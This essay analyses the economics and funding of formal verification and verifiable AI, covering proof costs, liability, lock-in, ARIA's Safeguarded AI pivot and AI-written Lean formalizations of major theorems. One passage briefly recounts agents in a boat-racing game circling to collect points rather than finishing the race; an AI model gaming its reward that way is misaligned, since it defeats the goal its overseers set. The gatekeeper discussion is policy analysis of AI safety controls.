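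Price was the main obstacle to verifying most software. At seL4's $290 a line, a proof of a 10,000-line program would cost $2.9 million. Suppose the program has 20 serious bugs and each costs its owner $20,000 to patch and explain to customers. Handling the bugs as they appear then costs $400,000, so the owner is right not to pay for a proof. If proof labour becomes ten times cheaper, the proof costs $290,000 and is the better choice if the specification costs less than $110,000.

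A company also had to find one of the few specialists who could write the proof, and then avoid changing its requirements, because re-verifying changes could be as slow as it was for seL4. A start-up that redesigned its product every month would have paid for proofs of software it no longer sold. AI agents help with the shortage of specialists and with redoing proofs, but they help less when customers can't say what they want.

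### When someone else bears the loss

The owner in the patching example paid for every bug, but owners often pay for only a fraction of the harm, because the people harmed by a failure aren't customers. For example, a hospital's supplier chooses the software, and the patients whose records leak have no say. Economists call such harm an external cost. A company that ignores it will spend too little on safety, even if its managers calculate perfectly.

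Open proof tools have a related problem. When a company improves Lean or verifies a free library such as libexpat, its competitors can use the result too. If an improvement costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of 20 firms, together they would gain $20 million, but no firm will pay for it alone. They could share the cost, but each would rather let the others pay.

Private companies give some of this work away. Kim reports that &Truth builds on Lean and plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source. Amazon benefits enough from Lean to employ its creator. Firms have reasons to fund shared tools that make their other products more valuable, but they will fund the parts they need, which may not include support for a hospital's old file formats.

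A project can lose money for a company and still be worth public funding. In an invented example, a company verifies a free library that reads medical scans. The specification and proof cost $3 million, and upkeep costs $200,000 a year for ten years. A few scanner makers pay a total of $500,000 a year for support. The proof lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach from 4% to 1%. A breach would cost hospitals and patients $40 million, so the proof prevents $1.2 million of expected harm a year.

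Money in later years is worth less than money now. The company discounts it by 12% a year because its investors want a high return, while a public agency discounts it by 3.5%.

| Value over ten years | To the company | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and proof | −$3.0 million | −$3.0 million |
| Upkeep | −$1.1 million | −$1.7 million |
| Support fees | +$2.8 million | 0 |
| Harm prevented | 0 | +$10.0 million |
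| Total | −$1.3 million | +$5.3 million |

The public column excludes the fees because the company's gain is the scanner makers' loss. A grant of $1.3 million would let the company break even, and the public would gain four times that amount. At a 12% discount rate, the public total is still $2.7 million, so the different discount rates don't explain the gap between the commercial and public returns.

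The result depends much more on how many breaches the proof prevents. The public breaks even only if the proof lowers the yearly chance of a breach by at least 1.4 percentage points. If most breaches start with a stolen password, a perfect proof of the library might lower that chance by only one point, and the agency should spend its money elsewhere. Grant applicants should therefore provide evidence about how past breaches happened.

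### Liability, insurance and regulation

The agency might not need to pay if the law made companies pay for the harm. If the scanner company owed hospitals and patients the expected $1.2 million a year, verifying the library would be profitable without a grant. Liability also lets the company choose its method, and it may know a cheaper way to prevent the breach.

Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the owners can lose at most $2 billion, so their expected loss is only $20 million. They would pay $15 million for a proof that removed the risk, but not $30 million, even though the proof would prevent $500 million of expected damage. Victims also have to show which system harmed them, which can be hard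 when several AI agents were involved.

Insurers could reward proofs with lower premiums. If an insurer cut a $1 million yearly premium by 30% for a verified product, a $900,000 proof would pay for itself in three years. To set that discount, the insurer needs a record of claims from verified and unverified products, and most AI systems have no long record. A faulty library used in thousands of products could also produce thousands of claims at once, a kind of risk insurers try to avoid.

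Regulation has the best record of creating demand for formal verification. Aircraft makers need approval before they can sell their planes, and aviation authorities accept formal proofs in place of some tests. But if a rule required only a proof, companies could prove something trivial. The regulator has to specify which property must be proved, and nobody knows how to do that for chatbots.

All three measures deal with harm to outsiders. They do much less to get shared tools funded, since a company that faces a large fine still prefers someone else to pay for Lean. A government with strong liability laws would therefore have less reason to subsidise proofs of particular products, but it would still have reason to fund open tools and specifications.

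### Whether AI is creating the demand by itself

AI-written code is already increasing the demand for checking, though much of the money goes to testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges* that Blacksmith's value nearly doubled in two months because AI tools were producing more code than customers' testing systems could handle. Customers with that problem may only want the same tests to run faster.

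Companies also buy formal methods tools to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had a Claude model describe part of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus add that such a description can help with testing and generating code before anyone has proved the whole program correct. These uses help sell verification tools, but a company that stops after fixing the bugs has not given its users a guarantee.

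Attacks may change the calculation more. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the models that would write the proofs, but the Bank of England, which has no such interest, also warned in November that freely downloadable models could give criminals advanced abilities. In the patching example, each bug cost $20,000 because the owner fixed it in time. If attackers exploit the bugs first and each one costs $200,000, waiting costs $4 million, more than even the handmade proof.

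Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that audits are using formal methods more as AI gets better at them. Least Authority sells such audits, so the report is weak evidence on its own, but the trend is consistent with firms' financial incentives. Attacks create demand for verification mainly among firms that suffer the losses, such as banks and crypto exchanges, and give little reason to invest in it to firms whose failures hurt other people.

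### Can verified software compete with learned models?

Even a well-funded verification programme would have little effect if nobody wanted to use its products. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but calls this approach "uncompetitive" as a replacement for general AI, because explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Some risk from learned models would then remain and still need to be managed.

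There is strong evidence that learned models outperform hand-written rules at the tasks that made these models famous. Programmers spent decades writing rules for recognising faces and translating languages before learned models did better. AlphaFold likewise predicted protein structures better than methods that relied more on hand-written physics. A funder who expects verified code to replace a frontier chatbot soon is very likely to be disappointed.

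The claim applies to less of the economy than it may seem to. If a tax office had a model calculate ten million returns at 99.9% accuracy, 10,000 would be wrong. It would do better to have the model write a program once, verify the program against the tax rules, and run it on every return at almost no cost. Hatfield-Dodds has also said that people should use explicit software wherever it does better. Most of the objection doesn't apply to a gatekeeper either, because the learned model still proposes the plan.

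Competitiveness also depends on who pays for failures. A delivery drone with a learned controller might earn $10 per flight but crash once in 10,000 flights, doing $200,000 of damage to people below, for an expected damage of $20 per flight. A drone with a gatekeeper might earn only $7 per flight because it refuses some profitable routes, but it avoids these crashes. If the company doesn't pay for the damage, it earns $3 more per flight with the learned controller. If it does pay, it loses $10 per flight with the learned controller and still earns $7 with the gatekeeper.

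Scaling could reverse the result again. If a better model crashes only once in a million flights, the expected damage falls to 20 cents per flight, and the learned controller is the better choice for the public too. The two controllers are equally good for the public when the learned one crashes about once in 67,000 flights. A regulator would need several years of flight records, or a very large fleet, to know whether a new model crashed more or less often than that.

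Hatfield-Dodds raises another problem, which better prices would not solve. With a simple loop of code, someone can repeatedly ask an AI that only gives advice what to do next and send its answers to a robot. A company that sells only verified tools can't stop a customer from doing this with a rival's unverified model, and the harm may again fall on people who bought neither product.

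## Judging whether spending on scale shuts out other research

Buyers and funders compare methods as they are today, after years of very unequal spending. A learned model may outperform a more verifiable one because learning is the better method, or because far more people have worked on it. If the second reason is correct, today's returns are a poor guide to where the next grant should go. Economists call the extreme case lock-in, in which early investment makes one technology cheaper to continue with, even if another would have been better.

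### How an early lead can decide the winner

The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how one technology can shut out another without anyone making a mistake. In his model, people choose between two technologies one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone who adopts a technology makes it more valuable to the next person. For example, a railway gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours (*Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net).

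Suppose AI labs are choosing between two methods. Each lab gives 10 points to the method it prefers and 7.5 to the other, then adds one point to each method for every lab that has already chosen it. These numbers are invented.

| Lab | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
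| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The first seven labs follow their own preferences. The eighth prefers B, but A is now worth half a point more to it, so it chooses A. That widens A's lead, and every later lab chooses A too. If the labs preferring A and the labs preferring B had swapped places in the order, B would have won. With these numbers, once either method gets three labs ahead, all later labs choose it. Each method has an even chance of getting there first, which takes nine labs on average.

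Labs can all end up adopting the worse method. Suppose B gains two points from each lab that adopts it, while A still gains one. If the first three labs all prefer A, which happens one time in eight, the next lab that prefers B values A at 10.5 and B at 10, so it chooses A. After 20 labs have adopted A, it is worth at most 30 points to the next lab, whereas B would have been worth at least 47.5 if the same 20 had adopted it.

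A funder who wants to keep B in use has to act early. In the original run, when A leads by three labs, a subsidy of just over half a point is enough for the next lab that prefers B to choose it, but when A leads by 23, the subsidy has to exceed 20.5 points. The abstract of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes such a path as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". A subsidy big enough to reverse the lead may also drive A out, even if the funder wanted to keep both in use.

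This argument depends on the returns to adoption continuing to rise. If they level off, both technologies can stay in use, and if crowding makes the popular one more expensive, the two share the market. Scaling has some of this crowding. Anthropic, for example, had to pay higher prices for short-term computing.

Real cases of lock-in are hard to prove. Arthur suggests that petrol cars overtook steam cars because one or two petrol designs were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam car's engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. This suggests that steam could have matched petrol, but not that it would have been better. An article on path dependence at the legal reference site FindLaw reserves "lock-in" for cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch at moderate cost, but don't. Nobody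 has shown that verifiable AI as a whole is such an alternative.

### Where AI has this kind of feedback

Chips are the clearest example. Training a neural network means multiplying large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how researchers in the 2000s began to use graphics processors, which chip makers had developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics processors.

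Neural networks then made enough money to pay for chips designed around them, and ideas that need other kinds of calculation fell further behind. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so the inventor of such a design can't easily get a chip made for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once and may lack efficient hardware.

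Hardware is less of an obstacle for proof work than it was for capsule networks, because proof checkers run on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful, and the models that write proofs use the same chips as other language models.

Software used to favour logic-based AI. Until the mid-1990s, universities expected AI students to master LISP or Prolog, languages well suited to logic, while people who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to write in lower-level languages. Today a student can train a small neural network in an afternoon with free software, but needs months to become useful with a proof assistant. People tend to choose projects that fit the tools they know, and later teach those tools to their own students.

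Career and publication pressures can strengthen the effect. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), reported that more and more AI researchers work for companies, where they can get hardware more easily. According to the Computing Community Consortium blog, the researcher David Danks recalled that a major AI conference once would not have invited anyone without a paper on neural networks. Danks had since seen much more diverse papers there, so this pressure can ease.

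Funders can strengthen or weaken the feedback. *Expert Survey* (2025) warns that without guidance, funders may follow the most visible labs and crowd out more useful work. But *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI has already moved on from several dominant approaches, including hand-written rules. American federal agencies had funded the alternatives long before anyone knew which would succeed. That history is evidence against permanent lock-in, though the earlier approaches never received hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

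### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

Two well-known essays explain why neural networks won, and they give funders opposite advice. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract.

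According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is why researchers keep adding it. Then the gains level off, while computing keeps getting cheaper. He also argues that encoding knowledge takes resources away from scaling computation, since "time spent on one is time not spent on the other."

Sutton names two general methods, learning and search. A program that tries millions of proof steps until a checker accepts the result is searching, and it improves with more computing. Sutton's lesson doesn't imply that everything written by hand, including a formal world model, will lose. It counts most against plans to replace a learned model with rules from experts, and less against a gatekeeper, whose hand-written world model only has to rule out dangerous actions.

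Hooker instead explains this history as a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had the main algorithm for training deep networks in the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and by 1989 had combined it with the network design that later transformed image recognition. But most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until graphics processors made them practical. A funder who judged by results in 1995 would have had good reason to cut research on deep networks.

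Both essays are consistent with the rise of neural networks, because both treat computing power as decisive. They differ on what would have happened with different hardware, and Hooker concedes that this is hard to test.

Logic-based AI offers a partial test because it once had its own hardware. In the 1980s engineers built computers for LISP and Prolog, and Japan's government backed a large project of this kind. The field had the languages and the students too. It still lost, partly because expert systems broke easily and were expensive to build and maintain. That favours Sutton's view, although cheap general-purpose computers also overtook the specialised machines before anyone could see what those machines could achieve.

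A better test would measure how quickly each method improves as its budget grows, on hardware that suits it. Suppose method A scores 60 with $1 million of computing and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while method B scores 40 and gains 10. At $10 million, A still leads by 65 to 50. B catches up only at $10 billion, and nobody will spend that much on a method that is behind.

For $11 million, however, a funder could run B at the two lower budgets and measure how steeply it improves. If B gained no more than A, even on suitable hardware, the lottery would not explain B's position well. A gain twice as large as A's would be a strong reason to run a larger trial, although two points are weak evidence of how B would perform at a thousand times the cost.

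Both supporters and critics of scaling risk judging its returns too early. In 2020 Hooker noted that nearly doubling the size of an image-recognition network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%, and compared the pursuit of scale to building "a ladder to the moon". Language models have improved greatly since then, in large part because of scale.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If spending on scale is shutting out other work, research should become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in an online archive of 1.84 million scientific papers, ending in August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used software to sort the abstracts into more than 500 topics, and measured how varied the topics were each year.

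One of their measures is roughly the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. Suppose a field has only two topics, vision and logic, and the distance between them is 1. If each has half the papers, the measure is 0.5. If vision has 90%, the measure falls to 0.18.

By this measure, variety rose strongly after 2012, as researchers took neural networks into new areas, and levelled off from 2017. Topics related to symbolic methods, the logic-based tradition closest to formal verification, lost share. Papers involving a company were less varied than the rest on all the measures. They also averaged 26.5 citations, against 13.6 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year, company papers still had about twice as many citations, so papers on a narrow range of topics may have had a wide influence.

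As the study acknowledges, it doesn't show that companies caused the narrowing. Several leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also appeared among the institutions with the narrowest research, although those estimates are imprecise. A topic's share of papers can also mislead. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 20,000, and its papers on proofs go from 100 to 400, their share falls from 10% to 2% even though their number quadruples. A funder worried about lock-in should therefore ask for the number of papers as well as the share.

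The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other subjects. Computing power is now far more concentrated in industry than authorship was then. A university group with 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have about 1/61,000 of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates for the five largest developers at the end of 2025. The group could still check proofs or study small networks, but it could not train a frontier model to test its method at that size.

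Counting the researchers who move to industry doesn't measure how many have left their field, because some continue the same work there. A formal methods specialist who joins an AI lab to verify its software is still working on verification, unlike one who joins to train chatbots. Funders would learn more by following the graduates of a few formal methods groups for five years after their doctorates.

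### What researchers expected from scaling in early 2025

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer, so the results on each topic may over-represent people with a strong interest in it.

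Just over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, but only 37% said reasoning must guarantee correct results. So even researchers who wanted more symbolic AI were not necessarily asking for proofs. The panel observed that formal reasoning was "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI.

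A second survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 27% of its participants agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. AI safety researchers were more inclined to agree, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 and 2.29 for the two other groups.

Both surveys record opinions from early 2025, and language models have changed a great deal since then. They now complete many long tasks without supervision and write proofs about software that people use every day. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview from a news site, found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Individual predictions from early 2025 are also dated. Marcus (2025) wrote that February, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, that pure scaling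 had failed and that he expected "a major correction, possibly soon", but Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue came afterwards.

The doubters were partly right, because training methods changed as well. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers automatically. One could call that more scaling or a new idea. Either way, checking tools entered mainstream AI because they made models better, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scale simply shuts them out.

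The dispute continues, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. The paper also describes an especially strong form of the doubt, that current systems may be unable even to invent the designs that would succeed them. This matters for lock-in because, if scaled models can do the research on alternatives, delaying it now will do less harm, since the neglected fields can catch up later. If the models can't do that research, those fields will need people who have maintained the expertise.

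### Where the money leaving language models is going

Investors have begun to back some of the doubters. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun argued before leaving Meta in 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue. It aims to build models that predict what will happen in an abstract description of the world, instead of predicting each word or pixel, and then use those predictions to plan. Transformer lists several other large bets:

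| Company | Recent funding | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | over $1 billion | Learned world models that can plan |
| World Labs | $1 billion | Learned models that generate interactive worlds |
| Ineffable Intelligence | over $1 billion | Learning from trial and error, without human examples |
| Odyssey | $310 million | Learned world models |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning |

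The first four raised at least $3.3 billion, about seven times the visible funding for the new verification projects, so investors can fund work outside the main path. Unlike the labs in Arthur's model, which consider only what each method is worth today, these investors are paying for what a method might be worth in ten years. They are also paying for reputations. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ineffable's founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea might not get funding.

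Little of this money is likely to help verifiable work. The four companies with the large rounds still train neural networks, and some expect to need scale too. Odyssey's chief executive compared today's world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and world models will need much more data to make the kind of leap that language models have made since then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly says of the field that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

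A learned world model can also predict well but be an unsound basis for proofs. Transformer describes a study in which researchers trained a model to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, then found that its internal map was full of nonsensical routes. A gatekeeper that relied on such a map could approve a journey along a street that doesn't exist.

Some of the alternatives may be harder to make safe. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they learn from. A system that learns only from its own experience doesn't start with those values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Systems like that would make a good gatekeeper more valuable, but it would still need funding.

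Unreasonable Labs comes closest to the logic-based tradition, and it raised about 0.4% as much as the other four. Its platform proposes scientific hypotheses and designs, not proofs. One of its showcase results was a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists from Transformer, neither an expert, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and thought its result looked similar.

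The risk of lock-in differs between kinds of verifiable AI. Verified code benefits from spending on scale, because better models make proofs cheaper to write. In the invented contest between labs, this is like giving B a point whenever a lab chooses A, so no lab that prefers B would ever leave it for A. Proofs about large neural networks, and systems built from parts that engineers can analyse, benefit much less, and each larger model is a harder target for them. Evidence of lock-in is most likely to appear in these two areas, as research groups that close, students who can't find a supervisor, or promising methods that nobody can afford to try on a larger network.

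## Finding out what will arrive without dedicated funding

A funder gains little by paying for something that others were about to build anyway. Economists use the word additionality for the part of a result that would not have happened without the funder's money. Grants for verified code are especially likely to have little additionality, because each better language model makes proofs easier to write. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, called off an £18 million award in 2025 for this reason.

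### Why timing decides the value of a grant

Suppose a laboratory asks for £18 million to teach a model to write proofs about power grids. The work would take two years, and the result would be worth £12 million a year to grid operators. (These numbers are invented.) If nobody else would build such a model for ten years, the grant buys eight years of benefits, worth £96 million. If general models will be able to write the same proofs two and a half years from now, the grant buys only six months of benefits, worth £6 million.

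The funder has to decide without knowing which will happen. If it puts the chance of early arrival at 70%, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 96 = £33 million, still well above the cost. On these numbers, the grant has an expected loss only if that chance is above about 87%.

However, the funder could spend the money on something else. Suppose spending £18 million on open proof tools would bring £50 million of benefits that nobody else would provide. The tools are then the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 51%. So a funder with a good alternative can cancel a project on much weaker evidence than a funder without one.

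### What ARIA planned in 2024

ARIA's programmes are supposed to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Safeguarded AI seemed to meet that test easily in 2024. ARIA observed that very little research went into quantitative safety guarantees, even within AI safety, because most people thought them impossible or too slow to be worthwhile. It designed each part of the programme to answer one objection.

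| Part of the programme | Objection to answer | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Widened the scope and added £18 million |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Companies will use mainstream AI instead | Dropped a planned second round on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

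ARIA also hoped to change how governments behave. It used a simple game-theory model to argue that rival countries could rationally agree to use the most advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. They would have to believe that this could make the world safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn at least 5% of what unrestricted AI could. ARIA guessed that people at the time expected 30 years and 3%. A successful programme might persuade them that 13 years and 6% were realistic.

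In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million grant to do the machine learning work. The winner would adapt frontier models to help experts build formal world models, reason consistently about them, prove that a plan is safe, and train controllers that a verifier can certify. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job and forecast their own results, allowing for general progress in AI. Any funder could ask for both, since together they come close to showing what the grant would add.

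### Why ARIA stopped the award

ARIA never chose a winner. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, was then running the programme and explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant, because many of the abilities it wanted would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer then suggested stopping the competition right away, which Dalrymple had not thought of doing so close to the deadline.

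ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that people and AI agents can use to write, store and check formal models and proofs. This was a large addition to the earlier budget for the software platform and its user interfaces, which was £14.2 million according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

Ammann, who defended the guaranteed safe AI design against its critics, has since taken over the programme. In a new thesis published in May 2026, ARIA conceded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and said it would work on making society more resilient instead. According to the programme's website, ARIA also changed direction because it now rejects its earlier hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does not protect against a criminal who runs a model without one, but a verified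 firewall might.

ARIA therefore chose cybersecurity as the first application. It warned applicants that AI is making software flaws much easier to find and exploit, and that defenders have to close every way in because an attacker needs only one. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million for projects that run in eight-week sprints, so that teams can aim higher as AI improves. Since the July 2026 deadline, it has awarded £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call has quarterly reviews, and ARIA can choose to make no awards in a given round.

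Scaling can overtake a research plan within months. ARIA published its call in June 2025 and had abandoned it by the end of November. But Dalrymple expected "many" of the abilities to arrive, not all of them. Two years after the original thesis, ARIA still thought a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid might be out of reach. Certified controllers were one of the four things the £18 million was for.

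We also can't tell from one case how often such cancellations are mistakes. Nobody will see what the £18 million laboratory would have produced. Cancelling a useful project is a harder mistake to detect than paying for a useless one, because there is no final report to read, and the funder may never find out.

### Testing the forecast on mathematics

Mathematics offers more evidence, because companies have built AI systems specifically for formal proof while general models were learning the same subject. In July 2024, the specialized systems were ahead. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google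 DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the students' time limit.

The specialists kept improving too. In December 2025 Axiom entered its prover in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. It solved eight of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the contest and the other four over the next few days. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that by May 2026 five leading journals had accepted articles that included the prover's proofs. The week before, OpenAI had announced that a general-purpose model had solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Axiom's prover leads Lean's public ranking of systems on hard formalization problems, with 264 solved, but the ranking covers only systems whose owners submit solutions.

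Two projects in the autumn of 2026 went far beyond contest problems. In each, AI agents formalized a known theorem by translating the published proof into Lean and filling in every step it left out.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Published by | Anthropic, September 2026 | Axiom, October 2026 |
| Time taken | 11 days | 24 days |
| AI used | Dozens of agents running a general-purpose model | Dozens of agents |
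| Human direction | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Direction by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, with a blueprint at the start |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize a proof of the theorem when Anthropic announced that Claude had finished a formalization. The human input consisted of remarks to the agents about what to work on next, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

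The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or about 460 for each line of the finished proof. Most of them were reasoning, failed attempts and other work that didn't end up in the proof. At $25 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for Anthropic's software proofs, the total comes to $150,000.

Claude's first attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory where part of that group works, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. If theorem C depends on A and B, one agent can prove A and another B, while a third proves C assuming both are true. Prove2Me also stores statements separately from their proofs, which speeds up checking, and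 describes each statement in plain language so that agents can find and reuse it.

Switching to better coordination software thus helped turn a failed attempt into a finished proof. The agents also started from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers had built over many years. The result that arrived "by default" therefore depended on other people's earlier work, some of it publicly funded.

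The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem gives a complete list of them, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages by around 100 mathematicians. A member of the Lean community wrote that people had no hope of formalizing something so long, but that AI might do a decent job soon (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

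Axiom used considerably more human help than Anthropic. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and 715 papers and books. The work also uncovered mistakes. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom proved it a different way.

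ARIA's forecast about proof search has held up well. Ten months after Dalrymple's explanation, a general-purpose model had written the largest Lean proof at the time, and in October Anthropic published Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries. It is less clear how much of this progress came from scaling alone. Axiom had $264 million to spend on formal proof, and its rival Harmonic raised $120 million in a single funding round. A public agency can leave a job to such investors just as it can to the large labs, but it should check whether they will still be funding it in a few years.

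### What better proof search leaves undone

Mathematics is also the easiest place for ARIA's forecast to come true. Mathlib already contained a precise statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved that statement and not a similar one. In most projects, the team has to write its own precise statement of what to prove.

Even short statements can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, includes two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem but make a false claim, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, although no one could prove it.

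Longer statements take much more work to check. To be sure that Axiom proved the right classification, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have read them carefully. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

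Specifications are therefore a good candidate for public money. A carefully checked definition in Mathlib serves everyone who later proves something about it. ARIA reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 thesis, writing that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is paying for tools that help people review them.

Formal world models have no counterpart in pure mathematics, so we can learn very little about them from the two big formalizations. One ARIA team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models. A language model can turn such interviews into equations, but someone has to supply the facts, such as that a particular warehouse loses its refrigeration on hot afternoons.

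AI may at least make some proofs about a world model easier. For example, a ball rolling around in a bowl never gains energy, because of friction, so if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, it can never escape. Engineers look for a quantity like this in more complicated systems, but for a power grid they may be unable to work one out by hand. A neural network can learn a candidate, and a checker can then test whether it has the required property. ARIA is betting on such "neural certificates", though they still depend on an accurate model of the grid.

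The evidence on shared libraries is mixed. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Few people doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so most of the value of formalizing it lies in what mathematicians can build on the result. They think Claude's 13 million lines probably have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing with a proof that follows a more modern route. They also describe how a company called Math, Inc. used AI to finish a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions before the team that had started the project. That team found cleaning up the company's code more trouble than starting again with plenty of help from AI.

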